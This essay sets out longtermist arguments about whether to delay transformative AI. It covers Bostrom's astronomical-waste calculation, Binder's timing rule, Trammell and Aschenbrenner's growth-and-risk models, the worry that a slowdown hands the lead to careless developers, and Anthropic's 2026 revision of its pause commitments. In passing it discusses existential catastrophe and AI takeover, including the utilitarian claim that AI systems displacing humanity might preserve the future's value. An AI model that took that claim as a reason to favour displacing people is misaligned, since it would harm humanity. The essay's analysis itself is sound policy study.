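# Longtermist arguments against delaying AI

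## Why longtermists usually prefer safety to speed

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better, over thousands or even millions of years, is "a key moral priority of our time". Much of the case for it rests on how many people could live in the future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, gives civilisation a 1% chance of lasting the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable, and assumes a population of ten billion people a century. The expected number of future people is then a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and settling other stars would raise it enormously. If those people matter as much as people alive today, a small change in the chance that they live, or live well, can outweigh almost any effect an action has this century.

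Longtermists who write about artificial intelligence usually care far more about whether advanced AI is safe than about when it arrives. A minority share their concern for the far future but still want AI soon, or at least oppose slowing it down.

The term "transformative AI" follows Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. A war that set civilisation back five centuries would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm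 trajectory*, suggests roughly that a future could keep at most about a tenth of its value and still count as an existential catastrophe.

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or institutions control the future for a very long time and nobody can dislodge them. The *Value lock-in* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways of doing good), uses a stricter definition, under which nobody can alter the values at all. Governments today can fall to foreign rivals or to their own people, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that a world government with AI-controlled police and armies might have neither to fear. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values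 and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions.

Delay here means deliberately making transformative AI arrive later. A slowdown lowers the pace of work, and a pause stops it for a time. One company or country can delay unilaterally, but coordinated delay requires rivals to agree to it and be able to check on each other. One example would be an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence, which Ord thinks is more plausible than people assume, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

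Another relevant distinction, from ethics, is between person-affecting and impersonal views. Person-affecting views count only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On such a view, curing Alzheimer's disease in 2035 instead of 2045 is a great good, because actual patients benefit. Impersonal views also count people who may or may not come to exist. Imagine that everyone alive chose to have no children and lived out a long, contented life. Someone with a person-affecting view would find little to regret, since nobody is worse off, while someone with an impersonal view would regret the loss of every good life that might have followed. Greaves and MacAskill therefore grant that early extinction tends to be only modestly bad, and possibly neutral, on person-affecting views. The usual longtermist case against extinction assumes an impersonal view.

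### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The standard longtermist reason for putting safety before speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which opens with what reads like an argument for speed. Bostrom observes that stars are burning with nobody there to use their light. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support good lives, so potential lives are lost for as long as people have not settled space. The title refers to this loss from delay. Later writers have often used the phrase for the loss from extinction instead, and the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry offers the term "astronomical stakes" for that second sense.

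Bostrom set aside an existing estimate of the loss, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost energy. His own, simpler calculation starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he estimates has about 10¹³ stars. Machinery built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds. For readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star.

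| Step | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once, and so lives per century | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives per second (a century has 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds) | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bostrom's printed figure per second | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The third row assumes that a life lasts about a century. Bostrom rounds generously to 10²⁹, but he says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge.

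At face value, this is an argument for speed. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add more than ten trillion lives, even on the biological count, and Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match that. The argument can also appeal to people who reject the utilitarian view that acts should be judged by the total well-being they produce, as long as they think that the value of good lives adds up and that a life does not count for less because it comes later.

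Bostrom then considers the chance that nobody ever settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. An existential catastrophe would forfeit all of that time. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He does not show the calculation, but it follows from his figures. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. At 10³⁸ lives a century, it contains 10⁴⁵ lives, and one percentage point of that is 10⁴³ lives in expectation. Delay loses 10³⁸ lives a century, so it would take 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years, to lose as many. A ten-year delay loses 10³⁷ lives, a millionth of what the percentage point is worth. Using the biological count instead divides every number of lives by 10¹⁵ but leaves the 10 million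 years unchanged, because the lives per century cancel out. The result therefore depends on how long the future is compared with the delay.

Ord has since given the comparison a more general form. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advance of all progress by δt years slides the curve to the left, and a delay slides it to the right. If humanity ends on a date that nothing we do can change, for instance because the Sun burns out, then the advance is worth about

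(v_end − v_now) × δt,

where v_now and v_end are the value per year today and at the end. In effect humanity skips a stretch at today's level and gains an equal stretch at the final level. The duration of the future appears nowhere in the formula. A better chance of survival, on the other hand, multiplies the entire area, and so grows with every year the future lasts. For a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near-term risks, and Ord thinks the second much easier to achieve. The comparison could tip the other way if value rose to a very high and very brief peak, since the final years would then dwarf the average.

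Delay would still lose a great deal of value in absolute terms. Greaves and MacAskill consider a civilisation that has 10¹⁷ people at its height, each with a life ten times as good as ours. One extra year of it would hold more than a hundred thousand times the value of the whole lives of everyone alive today. Longtermists who favour delay accept a loss of roughly that size because they think a very small improvement in the odds more than makes up for it.

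Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that well-being in the distant future counts in full. If we discount it by 1% a year merely because it comes later, a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Greaves and MacAskill know of no moral philosopher who would defend such a discount, though economists often apply one.

The other condition bears directly on AI. Bostrom shows that risk matters more than timing, but he does not argue that developing technology more slowly is safer. A utilitarian who follows his maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", should hurry if hurrying turns out to be safer.

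### What a case for speed has to prove

A little algebra makes the burden of proof plain. Let p be the chance of a good future if AI arrives on its present schedule, and p′ the chance if people delay it. Let s be the share of that future's value that the delay destroys. Delay is then the better choice whenever

p′ × (1 − s) > p.

Suppose a ten-year delay would raise the chance of a good future from 80% to 81%. For speed to be the better choice, s, the share of a good future's value lost to the delay, would have to exceed 1/81, or about 1.2%. Losing ten years out of a billion is a loss of one part in a hundred million, which is less than a millionth of that threshold.

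A longtermist who wants speed therefore has to show either that waiting lowers the chance of a good future, so that p′ is smaller than p, or that it lowers the value of that future by more than a tiny fraction. (If a delay left the odds exactly as they were, even a tiny loss of value would favor speed, but the good and bad effects on the odds would have to cancel almost perfectly.) Many longtermists have doubted that anything short of extinction could do lasting damage to the value of the future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disputes this, arguing that several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions that AGI enforces, would have extremely persistent effects. If so, a delay that let the wrong people found those institutions could greatly reduce the future's value even if humanity survived.

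Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a further difficulty for those who want all progress to come sooner. Suppose progress itself ends humanity, say through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. If we reach every stage a year sooner, we also reach the end a year sooner, and the only net effect is to lose one year at today's level. Ord does not claim that humanity will end this way. He notes that if the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, an advance has positive expected value once the chance that the end date is fixed, whatever the pace of progress, exceeds 10%. At 10%, a one-in-ten chance of gaining nine present years' worth of value balances a nine-in-ten chance of losing one. But historical evidence that progress has made life better doesn't show whether the end date is fixed or would come sooner with faster progress.

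The most common argument for speed is that advanced AI might cure diseases, halt ageing and make people rich, and that every year of delay means some people now alive die without those benefits. This argument meets neither of the two requirements, and is not meant to. Bostrom took it seriously in 2003, and thought it unwise to assume less than, say, a 1% chance that some people then alive might survive to enjoy the settlement of space. A person-affecting utilitarian who agrees must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, whereas a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses at length the interests of people now alive, and counts 170,000 deaths a day without superintelligence.

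Over ten years that comes to about 620 million deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of a quadrillion future lives, raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point would save around ten trillion lives in expectation, some 16,000 times as many. A longtermist can therefore accept everything in the argument from cures and still favour delay, provided the delay raises the chance of survival by something like a percentage point. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept the same facts and reasonably want AI soon.

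The arguments that are about the far future mostly concern the odds that it goes well. Some people argue that waiting is dangerous because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other hazards will keep threatening the world until it has advanced AI. Others expect a slowdown to give the lead to less careful developers. A political version of that worry is that democracies must build transformative AI before authoritarian states do. Some also fear that whoever holds power after a delay will have worse values than those who hold it now, and that AI will lock those values in.

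Other arguments concern the value of the future. The expansion of the universe puts some galaxies out of reach every year, so delaying space settlement leaves fewer to settle. Effective accelerationists, whose movement began in 2022 and wants technology to progress as fast as possible, argue from thermodynamics that acceleration serves life or intelligence as such. Some utilitarians argue that the lives of AI systems that displaced humanity could be worth as much as human lives. If they are right, an AI takeover need not eliminate most of the future's value, and delay provides less safety than its supporters think. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk is compatible with this argument because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans.

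## State risk, transition risk and the best time to build

The claim that waiting is dangerous rests on a distinction Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Until someone learns to deflect large asteroids, for example, the chance that one hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example, according to the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*. State risks give people a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a transition risk by itself gives them no reason to hurry or wait.

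Superintelligence would bring a large transition risk, but if the transition went well, it could end many state risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals its makers intend, could devise protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, or settle space so that civilisation could survive the loss of Earth. Bostrom adds that it could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Each year without it therefore prolongs exposure to risks such as nuclear war, and he expects the background danger to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but putting it off means living with a daily risk of a heart attack.

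AI itself also carries some state risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having existing models in use. If developers slow down, they take the same training steps over more months, so the training risk stays the same while the risk from models in use accumulates for longer. A pause stops the training risk while it lasts, but the risk from existing models continues. For Gan, extra time is valuable only if safety researchers use it to develop better protections.

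### Binder's timing rule

The best time to build depends on how fast waiting makes the transition safer and how much danger each year of waiting adds. In 2021, Binder combined these factors in what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. The model assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they like, that failure is an existential catastrophe, and that success ends all further risk.

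Let h be the background hazard, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from all causes while the world waits. Let p(t) be the risk that building at time t ends in catastrophe. (In the earlier comparison of delay with speed, p stood for the chance of a good future. Here it is the chance of a bad one.) The world lasts until time t with probability e^(−ht), so the chance of a good future is

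W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

To find the best t, take the logarithm, −ht + ln(1 − p), and set its slope to zero. Writing p′ for the yearly change in p, which is negative while safety improves, this gives

−p′ ÷ (1 − p) = h.

The left side is the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition. People should wait while that growth exceeds the background hazard, and build once it no longer does.

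How fast the risk is falling matters much more here than its size. If safety research were achieving nothing, the rule would imply building at once even at a 50% risk of catastrophe, because waiting would only add danger. A 5% risk that was falling by one percentage point a year would justify waiting at any background hazard below about 1.05% a year. The best time to build also depends on who is deciding, because a government that fears invasion faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole and so has reason to build sooner than would be best for humanity.

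Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that building today carries a 20% risk, and that the risk falls by about 5% of its current level each year:

p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.05t).

Then −p′ is 0.05p, and the rule is to build when p has fallen to h ÷ (0.05 + h). With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, p reaches that threshold, about 2%, after about 46 years. With a hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is about 17%, and p reaches it after 3.6 years. If the hazard is above 1.25% a year, the best time to build is now.

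Waiting helps much more when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 0.1%, the 46-year wait raises the chance of a good future from 80% to about 94%, and about half of that gain comes in the first ten years. A wait of a century is far too long by the rule, but it still leaves the chance at about 90%. At a hazard of 1%, the best wait raises the chance by only a third of a percentage point, and a wait of twenty years lowers it to 76%.

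In Binder's model, success is equally good whenever it comes. If the value of a successful future instead falls by a fraction v for each year of delay, the quantity to maximise becomes e^(−(h+v)t) × (1 − p(t)), and h + v replaces h in the rule. With h at 0.1% and v at 0.5%, the best wait falls from 46 years to about 12.5. Binder does not make this extension, and the 0.5% is invented, like the other numbers. The years lost from a billion-year future could never make v that large, but a steady worsening of the values that will shape the future might.

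The rule also helps explain why people who care mainly about those now alive tend to want AI sooner. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts death from any cause as the background hazard and sets it at 2.5% a year, assuming a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If the example's 20% risk falls at the same rate, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately.

### How large is the background hazard?

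Natural risks are much too small to justify hurrying. Ord puts their total at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly one in a million a year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive.

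Man-made dangers are harder to estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, the same figure that other writers often take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The table shows what several values of h would mean in the example above.

| Background hazard per year | Risk over a century | Best wait | Chance of a good future if built then | Chance after a 20-year wait |
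|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (Ord, natural risks only) | 0.01% | 184 years | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 46 years | 94% | 91% |
| 1% | 63% | 3.6 years | 80% | 76% |
| 1.25% | 71% | none | 80% | 72% |

Estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than the natural risk. Ord puts it at 10% this century, even after allowing for considerable efforts to prevent a catastrophe. McAleese also reports two surveys of experts, one with an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe and the other with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% in a worked example of development at full speed.

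Over a century, Stern's 0.1% a year comes to almost the same total as Ord's 10% for AI, but the two dangers don't have equal weight in deciding when to build. Waiting ten years exposes the world to only ten years of background hazard, about 1% in all, and in the example it cuts the risk of the transition from 20% to about 12%. To justify building at once, the background hazard would have to be high enough to make a catastrophe from other causes more likely than not this century.

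McAleese makes a similar comparison. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. He concludes that AI should be sped up if each year without it adds more than about 1% of other existential risk. Binder's rule is more favourable to delay. At a 50% transition risk, it favours waiting as long as other existential risks total less than 2% a year, because half of the futures they would destroy would have failed at the transition anyway. This threshold drops towards 1% as AI becomes safer. If the other risks stay below 1% a year, McAleese's numbers therefore favour waiting the full 50 years, until the transition risk is close to zero.

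He says his rate of one point a year is a guess, and other guesses differ enormously. In Gan's scenario, which draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the hazard from its models in 2.9 months. If the 20% risk in the example fell that fast, the best wait at a background hazard of 0.1% would be a little over two years instead of 46. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Some opponents of a slowdown doubt that it would make the transition any safer.

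The background hazard h may also not be constant. McAleese worries that synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology could bring dangerous transitions of their own while AI is delayed, so h could be low for twenty years and then jump. An aligned superintelligence might have protected people from these dangers.

### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. They begin with state risk alone. The yearly hazard, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology keeps advancing, civilisation passes through each level once, and its total exposure to risk is

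X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

The chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total exposure to risk. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator of X, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If a stretch of development carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 50 years to cross, the exposure is 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Crossing in 25 years would halve the exposure. People living through the faster crossing might see the yearly hazard climb more steeply and think the pace reckless, even though the total risk was lower.

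If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, even if development speeds up for a while. Stopping development permanently also leads to catastrophe in this model, because a hazard that never falls eventually causes one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The hazard might be much lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

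This argument assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how it can fail by supposing that the hazard equals A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1 ÷ (1 + t)² falls as safety measures improve over time, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total exposure is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, exposure is infinite and nobody survives. These two exponents are examples of the general case they give. Alignment research might be one such safety measure if it depends on years of work that nobody can speed up.

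They then add a government that can buy safety. People could consume as much as A, but they consume only a fraction x of it and give up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is now

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. Because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety could bring the hazard down over time.

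In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the government's best policy depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the best policy lets risk rise while people are poor and cuts it once they are rich. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, like the curve on which pollution rises and then falls as economies develop. Faster growth brings the safe, rich period forward, and the prospect of a better future gives the government more reason to protect it now. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy leaves no chance of surviving indefinitely.

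In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard today is 0.1%. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points, which is an enormous gain by longtermist standards, but AI could easily wipe it out. The leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, so if moving that fast also raised the risk from the AI transition from 20% to 21%, the overall chance of survival would fall slightly.

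The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves its duration, so total risk stays the same. Faster progress is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1. If development is the only source of danger, stopping completely is safest.

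A good safety policy changes this result. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which equals 5 with the simulation's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this threshold, because their formula assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory must have its own.

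The economist Charles Jones assumes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that ζ is 1, so the pace of development does not directly affect the total risk. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The choice depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for extinction risk that builds up over time. When the measure corresponding to γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI accelerates growth.

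A value of γ above 1 makes a rich society willing to pay for safety, but it also means that further riches are worth little compared with a risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in this case the benefits of faster consumption growth come mostly in the short run, while the loss from a catastrophe is permanent, so their argument for speed has to rest on improving the chance of survival.

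In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, takes this to mean that civilisation should not slow down. But a passage it quotes says that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest rate can be finite, in which case slowing down from any higher rate would make people safer.

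In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) explain when someone who cares only about survival should prefer faster AI. That person would have to believe that AI will soon speed up technological progress broadly, and that policymakers will balance consumption against safety well. They would also have to believe that risk depends mainly on the state of technology, or that it rises at most slightly more than in proportion to the rate of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that none of this bears on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular sectors. A pause in training the most powerful AI models could count as slowing one sector, since vaccine research and most other work would continue. The argument is a reason against such a pause only to the extent that AI drives progress in general.

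The assumption about policymakers is probably the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, similarly objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't go away when they become rich.

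### A delay that never ends

The timing rule depends on people building superintelligence when the right moment comes, and Bostrom worries that they might not. A short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, or governments could keep extending it without deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The risk of launching is immediate and most of the benefits come later, so delaying again can seem reasonable each time the planned date arrives.

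Development could also be postponed endlessly without anyone being irrational. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and so would personally prefer to wait a few decades. By then, other people have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if several developers could build superintelligence. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. A leading company that pauses alone can hold out only until a competitor catches up, but a tightly enforced worldwide ban would stop development everywhere.

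For a longtermist, giving up superintelligence for good could be worse than a long delay. If humanity can't reach most of its potential without it, doing so would itself be an existential catastrophe. The state risks that superintelligence might have ended would also continue.

In the earlier example, with a background hazard of 0.1%, a ten-year wait raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 87%. If a permanent delay were worth nothing, an 8% chance of the wait becoming permanent would cancel that gain. With a hazard of 1%, a 0.5% chance would be enough to cancel the advantage of even the best wait. But that assumption is too pessimistic if people could still make themselves safe and settle other stars by slower means, without superintelligence. The more likely that is, the less value would be lost under a permanent ban.

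### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is as valuable as longtermists think, because persistent dangers would probably end civilisation fairly soon. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation can expect to last about a thousand years. If each of those years is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten years, compared with more than 10 million in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Reducing the danger for a limited time doesn't help much either. If civilisation has a 10% chance of ending in each century, it can expect to complete nine more. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten.

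The objection weakens the longtermist case for delay because, if it is right, extra safety would protect a smaller future. It also weakens the argument for hurrying to escape state risk, which assumes that superintelligence would end the danger. Longtermists on both sides therefore depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that a dangerous period will be followed by a much safer one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted this idea without defending it well.

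Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in their defence that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, when new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism.

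Another possible reply is that most existential risk may come from a few transitions. Suppose humanity faces three, each with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and is almost perfectly safe afterwards. It has about a 51% chance of getting through all three, so a billion-year future would still be worth about half a billion years in expectation. *State vs. step risk* gives this view some support by arguing that man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks. But not all man-made risks fit this pattern, since the risk of nuclear war accumulates year by year.

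If this reply is right, it weakens the argument for speed. If most of the danger lies in the transitions, the years between them are fairly safe and the background hazard is low. In the example, a hazard of 0.1% or less favours waiting for decades. The argument for speed is stronger if another dangerous transition, perhaps in synthetic biology, is likely to arrive during the wait and an aligned superintelligence could make it much safer. People would then have reason to build superintelligence first, even if the years until then were safe.

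## The argument that a slowdown hands the lead to less careful developers

Binder's timing rule imagines a single decision-maker who picks the date for building superintelligence. In reality several companies and governments want advanced AI, and if one of them waits, the others need not. A longtermist can therefore think that humanity as a whole should wait and still oppose a slowdown that only some developers would join. The reasoning has four steps:

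1. The developers who would heed a call to slow down are the more careful ones.
2. The less careful ones would carry on.
3. Whoever is ahead when AI becomes dangerous largely determines how safely the world gets through.
4. So a slowdown that only careful developers join raises the risk of catastrophe.

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why people worried about AI don't campaign against AI companies as environmentalists campaign against oil companies. He answered that shaming would mostly hurt "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies such as Facebook, which he thought cared less about safety, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048.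 He expected OpenAI to try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even at some sacrifice, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

Alexander made up the dates, and he recognized that his argument depends heavily on them. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of research might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

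*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, paraphrases and then answers the argument that if safety advocates mainly slow the United States, people elsewhere "get to be the ones whose competence determines whether the world is destroyed".

Similar reasoning helps explain why people who fear AI have founded companies to build it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close, so that researchers can analyse the systems in detail. Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders and let them check their work without pressure from competitors. A company can do this only if it is well ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he writes that companies that care about alignment might race to reach the dangerous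 stage before companies that don't.

### A six-month lead

Suppose a careful developer is due to build transformative AI six months before a careless one. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful developer builds it first and 40% if the careless one does. Suppose also that each month of a pause lets the careful developer cut its own risk by one percentage point. All these numbers are invented.

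| Careful developer's pause | Who builds first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Careful developer, in January | 20% |
| Three months | Careful developer, in April | 17% |
| Nine months | Careless developer, in July | 40% |

By this argument, the three-month pause does no harm, because the careful developer still finishes first. A nine-month pause would give it time to cut its risk to 11%, but the careless developer would finish before then. The longer pause therefore adds 20 percentage points of risk. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" treats one percentage point of risk as equivalent to delaying space settlement by 10 million years, so the longer pause is as bad as a delay of 200 million years.

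In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls a pause no longer than a developer's lead "burning a lead" and a longer one "dropping out of the race". (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the piece.) A developer that drops out can still publish safety research for others to use, but it gives up its place at the front.

Developers rarely know exactly how far ahead they are. In the example, a three-month pause lowers the risk by three points if the lead lasts longer than the pause, but raises it by 20 if it doesn't. The pause therefore reduces expected risk only if the chance that the lead is too short is below 3/23, or about 13%. Even a developer that accepts the case for a short pause has a reason to end it well before its estimated lead runs out.

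The example also assumes that only the first system matters. Suppose the other developer still builds its system, that the second system is as dangerous as it would have been had it come first, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of surviving both is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, whichever comes first. For the order to matter, the careful developer has to use its lead to reduce the risk, such as by building defences against the second system, sharing its safety methods or getting the other developer to stop.

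### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic adopted this argument as company policy in 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise describe a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

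In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic says its earlier commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

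An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. It will do so if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the example, Anthropic would have to be ready to pause for three months but not for nine. It also promises to delay if it needs time to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument.

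Anthropic makes no commitment to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is the situation where the displacement argument is supposed to apply. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition when it announced the new policy. It said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections it had planned for later models, citing a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against state hackers as "currently not possible". Promising to wait for such protections could have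 meant an open-ended pause, and the displacement argument is strongest against long pauses.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the change. He says earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but acknowledges that readers could easily have thought otherwise. One commenter on the piece recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them.

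### Is the race worth winning?

Grace begins her reply with the idea of an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each choose whether to build weapons. A player who builds loses one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten units, so building is the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace then supposes that building might destroy everything, in which case each player loses ten units. The table gives one player's expected payoffs.

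| Chance that building destroys everything | Player's choice | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build | −1 | +9 |
| | Hold back | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | Build | −6 | −1 |
| | Hold back | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | Build | −11 | −11 |
| | Hold back | −10 | 0 |

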